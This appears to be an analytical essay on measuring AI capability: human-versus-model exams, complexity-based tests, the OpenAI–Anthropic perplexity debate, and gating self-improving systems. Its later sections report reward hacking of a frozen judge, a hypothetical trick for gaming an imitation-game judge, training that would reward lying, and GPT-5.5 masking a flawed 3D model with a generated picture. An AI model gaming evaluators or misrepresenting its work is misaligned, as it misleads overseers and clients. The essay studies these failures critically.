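Epoch's index sets its scale by fixing the scores of two AI models, so a score of 166 has no stated relation to human ability. Adding people would require choosing which humans and tasks to include, and what access and effort to allow. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human" specifies none of these.

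Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, made those choices explicit for a set of easy questions. The test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the first version in each family so that at least one of five models from spring 2026 would fail it at least once in four attempts. They kept a family only if at least three of four people, working alone with pen and paper, solved its first version.

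They gave each question six times to 18 models, nearly all of them released after the questions were written. The table shows the five best and Fable 5.2. The last column is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
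| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one attempt, but averaged only 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistency. This measure is severe, because one wrong answer in 24 attempts at a family lowers the family's score from 1 to 0.33. A random choice of four attempts per version avoids that error only a third of the time. Still, small error rates compound in the same way for a user who relies on a model every day.

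GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have nearly equal ability scores, but Astra leads by almost 19 points on consistency and Fable leads by 17 points on Epoch's work tasks. Refusals account for some of Fable's deficit on consistency, where it would score 76.9% if refusals and other failures to answer counted as correct.

The exam gives no evidence that people are more reliable overall than the best models. On the first versions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that people found hard. Twelve of the 18 models did better than this on one attempt, although their figures cover all four versions. Nobody measured how consistent people are, but a person who erred independently on 9.2% of attempts would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time.

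The exam does give evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra isn't better than people at every task. The model's failures are concentrated in the equivalent of about 11 questions that it almost never gets right, in families whose first version most people solved. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong, the exam can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. But one kind of task that people do reliably better is enough to refute a claim of superiority on every task.

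*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger human lead on 17 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The test dates from July, and newer models may do far better, but the results show that models with a strong record in mathematics and coding could still do poorly on these visual tasks at that time.

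Different questions are also hard for people and for models. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 categories of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

This is a problem for any scale that assigns one ability to everyone. If humans had a higher θ than GPT-5.5, the formula would give them the better chance at every mathematics problem. If GPT-5.5 had the higher θ, it should have beaten people at counting loops. Separate scales for mathematics, vision and other skills would describe both better, but then neither would necessarily rank higher on every scale. An index could still show that a model has a higher average than a stated group of people on a stated set of tests, but not that the model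 is strictly more intelligent in the sense of being at least as good at everything.

### When every system passes or every system fails

A question distinguishes between systems only if its difficulty is near their abilities. The table shows the formula's results, with a slope of 1, for two systems with abilities of 1 and 2.

| Difficulty of the question | Chance for the weaker system | Chance for the stronger system | Gap in percentage points |
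|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| 7 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 |

The expected difference between the two systems reaches twice its standard error with about 30 questions of medium difficulty, but it would take about 2,000 of the very easy or very hard questions.

A perfect score is worse still, because it sets no upper limit on ability. The probability that a system answers all 100 questions of difficulty 0 correctly is 0.8% if its ability is 3, 51% if it is 5, 91% if it is 7 and 99.5% if it is 10. A perfect score therefore makes an ability of 3 unlikely but hardly separates 7 from 10, and the best-fitting value is infinite. Elo ratings have the same problem with a player that never loses. Ho and colleagues keep their estimates finite by adding a small penalty for extreme values, so the penalty would determine how high a model with perfect scores on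 every test ranks.

When every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, nobody can tell whether the benchmark is slightly too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics or software only if a model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

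Humanity's First Exam shows that whether a test distinguishes between models can depend on how the same answers are scored. When Kelly and colleagues counted a question family as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, the top 11 models all scored 100%. When they required success in all 16, those models scored between 67.6% and 92.4%. The stricter rule measures how careful the models are on easy tasks, but it can't show whether one of them could solve a problem that the others could never solve. Testing that requires harder questions, and someone has to know how hard they are before any system has solved them.

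## Difficulty scales that do not depend on human performance

An examiner can write a question that would otherwise be too hard for them to answer by starting from the solution. Suppose the examiner goes through the periodic table in order and writes down the first letter of each chemical symbol: H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. Writing the list takes a minute, and checking that the next letter is M takes less. Someone who sees only the letters has to find the rule, which gets much harder as the rule gets longer. If a rule has six steps, each one of 32 operations such as reversing the order or skipping every third item, there are about a billion possible rules, but the examiner only has to choose one and carry it out.

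Puzzles like this are inverse problems, which give the output of a process and ask what produced it. They let a weak examiner test a stronger candidate and mark the answers without a cleverer judge. But the examiner needs to know how hard each puzzle is. Item response theory estimates difficulty from test results, so it can't rate a puzzle that nobody has solved, and SepaRank gives no credit for a question that everyone fails equally. Some researchers have instead defined difficulty by the length of a computer program, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can solve the puzzle.

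### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious scale of this kind is the universal intelligence of Legg and Hutter, the weighted total mentioned at the start. Its formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and its upper limit is the same in every environment. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), depends as before on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Σ is the sum over all environments that a computer could simulate.

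An invented example has just two environments, a simple game and a complex one.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Complex game | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 0.9/8 = 0.113 and B scores 0.8/8 + 1/1,024 = 0.101. A therefore ranks higher, although it fails at the complex game and is only slightly better than B at the simple one.

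The score is a weighted total, so any two agents either tie or one scores higher than the other. The formula does not refer to people, and the scale extends far above human level.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method can rule out a program shorter than the best one found so far. The weights also depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. If another machine had a 3-bit program for the complex game and a 10-bit program for the simple one, B would score 0.126 and A would score 0.001. Such changes are limited because one machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, but a 100-bit interpreter still allows a weight to change by a factor of 2^100.

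Simple environments also dominate the total. The standard way of coding programs keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1, so a finite set of environments must account for more than 99% of the weight, and infinitely many others for the rest. If there were one environment for each program length from one bit upward, the seven simplest would account for 99.2%. An environment that needs 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, has a weight of about 10^−301. Two agents whose performance differed only in such environments would have nearly the same score, even if one was far better at everything people care about.

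### From program length to a usable test

Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity, K, with a measure that a computer can calculate, possibly Levin's Kt. For each program that produces a given output, Kt adds the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run, and the lowest total is the output's Kt. A computer can finish this search because, once it finds one working program, it can ignore every program that is too long or too slow to beat it. Kt is also directly related to difficulty, because a solver that tried programs systematically, giving more time to the shorter ones, would find the answer within about 2^Kt steps, and each additional bit of Kt doubles that limit.

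Hernández-Orallo used Kt in the 1990s for the original C-test, which consisted of letter series like those in IQ tests. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that the definition behind the C-test was the only formal definition of intelligence they knew of that had led to a usable test, and that people's results on the test were intuitively reasonable. The programs used to measure Kt ran on a minimal computer with no stored knowledge. On such a machine, the letters from the periodic table look almost random, because a program would have to contain the whole list to produce them.

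Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces that computer with a language model, which already contains the periodic table. The new test, C-test ONE, shows a candidate the beginning of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small open model. To find the difficulty of a sequence, the examiner looks for the hint that gets the reference model to the right continuation at the lowest total cost:

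difficulty = −log₂ P(hint, given the visible terms) + log₂(tokens generated).

P is the probability that the reference model assigns to the hint, and a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the hint for the letters above is "chemical elements". If the model gives "chemical" a probability of 1/64 and then "elements" a probability of 1/4, the hint adds 6 + 2 = 8 bits. If the model then generates 1,024 tokens before it finishes the right answer, the running time adds 10 bits, for a total difficulty of 18 bits. When the model needs no hint, only the running time counts.

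A sequence is a fair question only if it has one sensible continuation. After a, b, b, c, c, the rule "the nth letter n times" gives another c, but "one a, then each letter twice" gives d. The rules are about equally simple, so C-test ONE would reject the item in this form. The examiner can show more terms until every rule that fits them but continues differently is clearly more complex than the simplest rule. The required margin is the complexity of the simplest exception clause, which prevents "the odd numbers, except the seventh" from competing with "the odd numbers". Arbitrary lists also fail this check, since the rule has to be simpler than a list of the terms.

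### What C-test ONE found

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the items by combining facts to recall, such as the months, with transformations, such as reversing one list and interleaving it with another. The items then had to pass three checks.

| Stage | Requirement | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | – | 151 |
| Valid | Repeated runs of the rule give the same sequence | 107 |
| Unquestionable | No equally simple rival found | 71 |
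| Certified | Qwen3-14B continues the sequence correctly when given a hint | 51 |

Twelve language models then attempted each item three times. On the 51 certified items, difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success across all models, so the measure predicted quite well which items they would fail. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlation was −0.65. Running time contributed almost nothing, since counting only the hint gave −0.78. A simpler measure, the improbability of the visible terms, gave −0.68, which means that much of the prediction doesn't depend on finding a hint.

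A model's ability on this scale is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%. Across the ten models that are on both this scale and Epoch's index, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76. That is encouraging for a test made only of sequences, but with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.94.

The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly could not solve the hardest certified items. Its fitted success rate was above two-thirds up to 129 bits and below one-third from 190 bits, while the hardest certified item was at 380. A much weaker model, with 14 billion parameters, could help certify these items because it was given a hint that GPT-5.6 Sol was not. Hernández-Orallo describes the range from 190 to 380 bits as sparse, so there are few items for telling two stronger models apart.

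The reference model also affects the results. The table shows the difficulty, in bits, at which a model's fitted success rate would be 50%, calculated from the published ranges for each of the three reference models.

| Candidate | Qwen3-14B (51 items) | Phi-4 (38 items) | Qwen3-8B (32 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 152 | 239 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 153 | 221 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 141 | 152 | 203 |
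| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 144 | 142 | 205 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 78 | 121 |

Haiku scores far below the others under all three reference models, but GPT-5.6 Sol's clear lead under Qwen3-14B disappears under Phi-4. Under Qwen3-8B, the four highest values are extrapolations, because its hardest item was at 190 bits. Choosing a reference model fixes the scale. Hernández-Orallo's choices are sensible, but a different choice can change the order of the leading models.

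### What the bits measure

Hernández-Orallo presents the bits as a ratio scale, on which zero means no difficulty and each extra bit doubles the search. A better model tries better ideas first, so the 73-bit gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku reflects how improbable the hints were to Qwen3-14B more than how much work either candidate did. GPT-5.6 Sol obviously didn't do about 10^22 times as much search as Haiku, which is what the gap would mean if the scale described the candidates' own work.

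The scale also gives higher scores to long rules. Even 100,000 tokens of reasoning add only about 17 bits, so most of the difficulty of a 190-bit item must come from the hint. If each word adds six bits, that hint is about 29 words long. A puzzle with a short but brilliant solution can't reach this level unless the reference model assigns that solution an extremely low probability. A rule with arbitrary numbers gets extra bits for every digit. The seven digits in the rule "3.253n^0.734" would take about 23 bits to guess, but a candidate could work them out by fitting a curve to the visible terms. This is why the theory treats Kt as an upper limit on difficulty.

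Marking errors are a more serious problem for a test meant to assess candidates more intelligent than its examiner. "Unquestionable" means only that Gemini 3.6 Flash found no rival rule as simple as the intended one. A more intelligent candidate might find one, answer accordingly and lose the point. This would happen most often to the candidates the test is meant for, and nobody would notice without reading their explanations.

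C-test ONE has so far used only sequences, mostly with English words and Western general knowledge. No people have taken it, so the ability of 160 bits cannot yet be compared with a human result, though volunteers could easily attempt the same items. Some candidates refused many of the questions, so Hernández-Orallo ran three of the Claude models with a fallback, and their scores may not describe those models alone.

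SuperARC, published by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues in 2026, also tests candidates on sequences of increasing complexity. It uses a fixed collection, mostly strings of 0s and 1s, to exclude the general knowledge that C-test ONE deliberately includes. According to Hernández-Orallo, its main finding is that language models asked for a sequence's rule mostly give the equivalent of "print the sequence", which predicts no further terms. He objects that SuperARC doesn't check for rival continuations. He designed the competing test, but his objection is sound, because without that check a candidate can lose points for finding a different rule that is just as simple.

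### Perplexity

Perplexity measures a model by the probabilities it assigns to a fixed text, whereas C-test ONE uses the probabilities that a fixed model assigns to hints to measure questions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gives each token a probability after seeing the tokens before it. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and perplexity is e raised to that power.

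The table gives invented probabilities for two models, treating each word as a token and starting from "I".

| Actual next word | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| like | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| chocolate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| Perplexity | 2.15 | 2.92 |

For Model X, the average is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely words each time, compared with 2.92 for Model Y. A lower number is better. On a fixed text, any two models can be compared, and the comparison is transitive.

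People proposed using prediction to measure intelligence long before today's language models. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can give probable text a short code. Legg and Hutter describe Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing Test with text compression. A program that predicted human dialogue extremely well could pass the Turing Test by giving the replies a human would probably give. This is close to statistical imitation, since a model gets the lowest possible loss on B's messages by assigning each one the probability that B would send it.

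Predicting human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, however. Suppose a document gives a 300-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply the factors, but a model that reliably predicted them would have to factor the number. Ordinary text contains many such inverse problems, such as experimental reports that give the method before the result.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

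On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be.

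OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on unseen text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These differences compound over many tokens, so a fall of 0.15 in the average makes 1,000 tokens of the actual text e^150, or about 10^65, times more probable.

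Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a model then goes through reinforcement learning, where it practices tasks such as coding and solving science problems, and the loss doesn't measure what it gains there. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used against the proposal, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

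| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss roughly indicates its minimum capability, but not how capable it could be. He also warns that a limit on loss alone could push companies toward smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning.

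The figures are strong evidence against using perplexity to rank finished models, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that a lower loss helps when the later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss has the higher score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. That model may also have had better reinforcement learning, so its higher score can't be attributed to the lower loss alone.

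OpenAI's curve has the same weakness over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the curve measured intelligence, models would have improved very little in 2024 and 2025, when they learned to reason at length.

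Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses. Among open-weight reasoning models, the Epoch score at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the score of the best such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Comparing perplexity alone would therefore have missed roughly half the improvement. Ivanov isn't sure that the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern.

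Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each uses its own test text and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a document, with a total loss of 100. If one model divides the document into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but both companies would still need to use the same unseen text. Kaplan says only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, so the curves can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better base model.

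Even when models are scored on the same text, an average can hide the abilities that matter most. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token document contain the key steps of a proof. A model that learns to find those steps, raising its probability for each of the ten tokens from 1% to 90%, lowers its log-perplexity by 0.045. Another model can get the same improvement without learning to find them, by raising its probability for each of the other 990 tokens from 80% to 83.7%, perhaps because it is slightly better at predicting punctuation and stock phrases.

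Altman and Brockman also want limits relative to people, but a log-perplexity of 0.76 has no human counterpart. Researchers could calculate a loss for programmers by asking them to guess the next token in OpenAI's code. Programmers rarely practice that skill, though, and their scores would be a poor measure of how well they can write software.

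## Whether such a measure could guide a system that improves itself

Mitropolsky hoped that models could improve themselves in a closed loop, without people supervising each step. Such a loop needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and a measure of intelligence could provide it in two ways. The measure can be a *gate*, used only to decide whether a finished new version replaces the old one, or a *training target*, used as the reward that shapes the new version. It is more likely to fail as a training target, because training makes thousands of small changes and reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks that nobody intended to reward.

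### Wins, proofs and benchmark scores as gates

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest version played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong version would have passed this test by luck only about 2% of the time, but a slightly better version, one that would win 52% of games in the long run, would have failed about nine times in ten.

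Its successor, AlphaZero, had no gate and always learned from games played by its latest version. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This shows that self-improvement could work without a gate, but not that the gate did harm, because the programs differed in other ways too. AlphaZero still had a reliable reward, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

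The strictest requirement for a self-improving system is that it prove each change useful before making it. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes such a program, which may rewrite any part of its own code. The designer supplies axioms describing the hardware, the initial code and a utility function that defines "useful". The proof must also show that making the change now is better than searching for a different one. A designer could build the Turing comparator into the utility function, but the program would then have to prove claims about how two language models would behave in conversation, which nobody knows how to do.

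Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice even for modest changes. An extra tool, for example, might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the agent's language model. Their system therefore replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studies the record of its own results, proposes a change and edits its own code, and the system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark. The language model stayed the same throughout.

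This gate is loose because every agent that can still edit code enters an archive, and a high score only makes it more likely to become a parent. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two whose scores dropped, so a gate that required improvement at every step would have cut off that line. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a gate. Their comparison without an archive kept the newest working version whether it was better or worse, so the effect of a strict gate remains unknown.

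Their Polyglot results also show how a noisy test overstates the winner's ability. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Choosing the highest of many scores favors agents that were lucky on the search tasks or had become specialized in them.

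Later systems changed what the test measures or what the system may edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing that performance exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it.

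In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at improving itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, because editing its own code is a coding task, but an agent that got better at writing poetry might be no better at changing its own program. Their system can therefore also edit the procedure that proposes changes. Its score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing tool, though it started at 0 only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. They say that the results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the system could not edit its own tests.

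### Training against a judge that also learns

Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest using the generalized Turing test as a training target, but they didn't try it. They had in mind something like a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and another is trained to tell them from the real thing. Each learns from the other's successes, so the imitations and the judging should improve together.

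The closest trial so far is in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the behavior of a "teacher". The main student, Qwen2.5-14B, could learn only from the written answers of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat.

1. The student and the teacher answer the same request.
2. A discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring output, learns to give the teacher's answer the higher score.
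3. The student's reward is the score of its own answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. Both models repeat this with new requests.

GPT-4o then rated answers to 500 requests that the researchers had held back from training.

| Model | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 |
| Student trained to copy the teacher's answers | 50.6 |
| Student trained against the discriminator | 52.1 |
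| Teacher | 51.7 |

Ye and colleagues call the trained student comparable to its teacher. The ratings are weak evidence that it caught up in ability, because the untrained student was only 1.7 points behind. On another set of requests, the untrained student was already ahead, by 50.0 to 49.9. The ratings do suggest that adversarial training worked better than plain copying, since it scored higher with all five students and on all four sets of requests.

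When the discriminator, which acts as the judge, was frozen, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. There was no sign of this over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. A fixed judge such as Opus, which gave the clearest hierarchy in the nine-model experiment, might therefore work as an occasional test but fail as a source of reward.

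A judge can also be too good for the student to learn from. When the researchers skipped the student's initial training on the teacher's answers, a smaller student was rated 49.7 instead of 50.8. They think the discriminator could tell the student's answers from the teacher's too easily at first. The generalized Turing test would make this worse, since its verdict is only "same" or "different". A discriminator's score can reward an imitator for coming closer, but if the distinguisher catches every attempt, they all earn the same reward and the imitator has nothing to learn from.

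A judge that keeps learning doesn't provide a stable scale either. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward from such a judge, called a discriminator, depends on which of the student model's answers it learned from. The same answer can earn different rewards at different times, so a rising reward doesn't necessarily mean that the student is becoming more capable.

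### What the reward would pay for

In distillation, a model imitates a stronger teacher, but a system improving on its own has only its earlier versions to imitate. An unchanged copy of B already passes for B, so rewarding it for passing would not push it to change, and a weaker model could at best match B. A model might get B to accept it more often than B accepts its own copies, as GPT-4.5 did with human judges, but it could do that by exaggerating whatever features B judges by.

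Imitation could still combine the skills of several models. If one were best at chess and another at translation, a third that learned to imitate both would acquire both skills, provided the judges tested them. But the gains would end once it matched the best model at each skill.

Rewarding a new version, A, for being "strictly above" its predecessor, B, removes this limit, since A is also rewarded when B can't imitate it. Suppose A now solves 60% of a certain kind of mathematics problem, while B solves 50%. If A sets one such problem per game and answers "same" when the reply is correct, its distinguishing advantage is ½(0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. If A sets ten problems per game and answers "same" when at least six replies are correct, the advantage rises only to about 0.13.

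Suppose A has learned nothing except to answer every question about the weather in exactly 17 words, and to ask about the weather whenever it is the distinguisher. Its copies share the habit and B doesn't know about it, so the advantage is close to 0.5. A small amount of training could teach this trick, which would produce ten times the advantage that the mathematical gain did with one problem. B could discover the trick by interviewing a specimen of A first, but only if it asked about the weather and noticed the word count. Such an interview wouldn't help against the program with a secret key.

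Today's models already look for cues of this kind. Among the games that Mitropolsky and colleagues could analyze, 88.5% included at least one probe of identity, style or a similar cue, and only 7.2% included substantive questions but no such probe. Telling the distinguisher to ignore style might work for a while, but training would still reward any version that got around the instruction.

A separate judge doesn't solve this. If the judge is fixed, the models can learn its weaknesses, as the student did with the frozen discriminator. If the judge learns to tell A from B, it will learn the weather trick too, because no other clue separates them so well.

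The game would also train models to lie. Opus lost a game by admitting that it was posing as Gemini, and rewarding it for winning would teach it to keep denying this.

### A chain of better versions that leads back to the start

Mitropolsky expected each new model to do everything that earlier models could do "and a bit more". A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can't guarantee this. The table shows three invented versions. As the distinguisher, each version tests for only one skill and fails any player that lacks that skill.

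| Version | Skills | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chess, arithmetic | Chess |
| 2 | Chess, poetry | Poetry |
| 3 | Poetry, arithmetic | Arithmetic |

Version 2 is strictly above version 1 because it can play chess and so passes for version 1, while version 1 can't write poems and so can't pass for version 2. By the same reasoning, version 3 is strictly above version 2, and version 1 is strictly above version 3. Every step from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 would therefore pass the gate, even though each step gains one skill and loses another.

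Requiring a new version to pass for every earlier one would prevent this circle, because version 3 would fail version 1's chess test. Ten new versions would then need 55 comparisons with predecessors instead of ten. A new version could still lose a skill that none of its predecessors' tests covered. The transitivity theorem described earlier would rule out such circles only if the versions, when acting as judges, behaved in ways that real models have no particular reason to.

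### Ten generations with 40 games per test

Suppose a developer accepts a new version if it is strictly above the previous one at a tolerance of 0.1. Each direction of the comparison uses 40 games against the distinguisher's own copy and 40 against the imitator, so testing one generation takes 160 games and testing ten takes 1,600.

Suppose first that each new version is indistinguishable from the last, and that every distinguisher accepts half of the players it meets. A given version will still pass the gate as strictly better about 2.8% of the time by luck, and the chance of at least one such false approval in ten generations is about 25%. At zero tolerance, the chance of a false approval is 25% for each version, and the chance of at least one in ten generations is 94%.

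Suppose each new version has a new quirk, so its predecessor can never imitate it, but has also lost a little ability. The predecessor accepts all its own copies and catches the new version in 10% of games, so the true advantage is 0.05, well within the tolerance. The new version passes if the predecessor catches it at most eight times in 40 games, which has a probability of 98%. The probability that all ten versions pass is 86%. But if each version lost a different ability and the original could detect every loss, the original might catch the tenth version in every game, an advantage of 0.5.

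Medical statisticians call this problem "bio-creep", in which a series of approved updates, each almost as good as the last, leads to a clearly worse product. Even if the losses only added up, keeping the total loss below 0.1 over ten generations would require a tolerance of 0.01 per generation. That is far below the standard error, which can reach 0.056 with 40 games of each kind.

Testing several candidates makes it more likely that one will pass when it should fail. If the predecessor would catch a candidate in 30% of games, the true advantage is 0.15 and the candidate should fail, but it still passes 11% of the time. If the developer tests five such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 44%.

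Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose controlling these errors with a budget for the system's whole lifetime. The developer sets a total risk δ of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and test number k may use δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to no more than δ, however many tests follow. With δ at 5%, the first test may use 2.5% and the tenth only about 0.045%. In the 40-game example, a measured advantage would need to be about 0.11 to count as real in the first test and about 0.19 in the tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the mathematical gain of 0.05 in the tenth test, the developer would need about 870 games of each kind.

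One experiment tested this on a program that adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, a quick check on eight tasks let through at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the budget and a longer confirmation test, this never happened, but the process took 8.9 times as many evaluations. The average share of tasks solved at the end was only modestly higher, at 77.7% instead of 75.8%. An ordinary 5% confirmation test at each step did just as well in this experiment.

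Playing more rounds doesn't solve the problem with the imitation game. Wu and colleagues can guarantee steady progress only if every test uses the same measure of success and the system can't alter its evaluator. But in the generalized Turing test, each accepted version becomes the next judge. Ten perfectly reliable verdicts would show that each version passed the test judged by its predecessor, but not that the tenth was better than the first.

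### When models judge their own work

Comparing the quality of work, instead of asking who produced it, would remove some incentives for quirks. But a model may not be a fair judge of its successors. In Epoch AI's November study, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that judged its successor this way could reject an improvement for being unlike its own work. Resemblance is the only criterion in the imitation game, so this bias would be part of the test.

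The obvious alternative is human judging, which is slow. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, acknowledge that marking Epoch's work tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, takes more effort than marking most benchmarks. A system that needed such marking for each of thousands of training steps would hardly be improving itself without human help.

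The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging of freelance work with an AI agent that opened the files, inspected them as a client would and decided whether the client would accept them. Its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* nevertheless concludes that human judges remain necessary. In one example, GPT-5.5 was supposed to deliver a 3D model of a building. The 3D model was badly formed and had no surface textures, but GPT-5.5 also supplied an attractive picture of the building that it had made with an image generator, so a judge who relied on the picture would have rewarded poor work.

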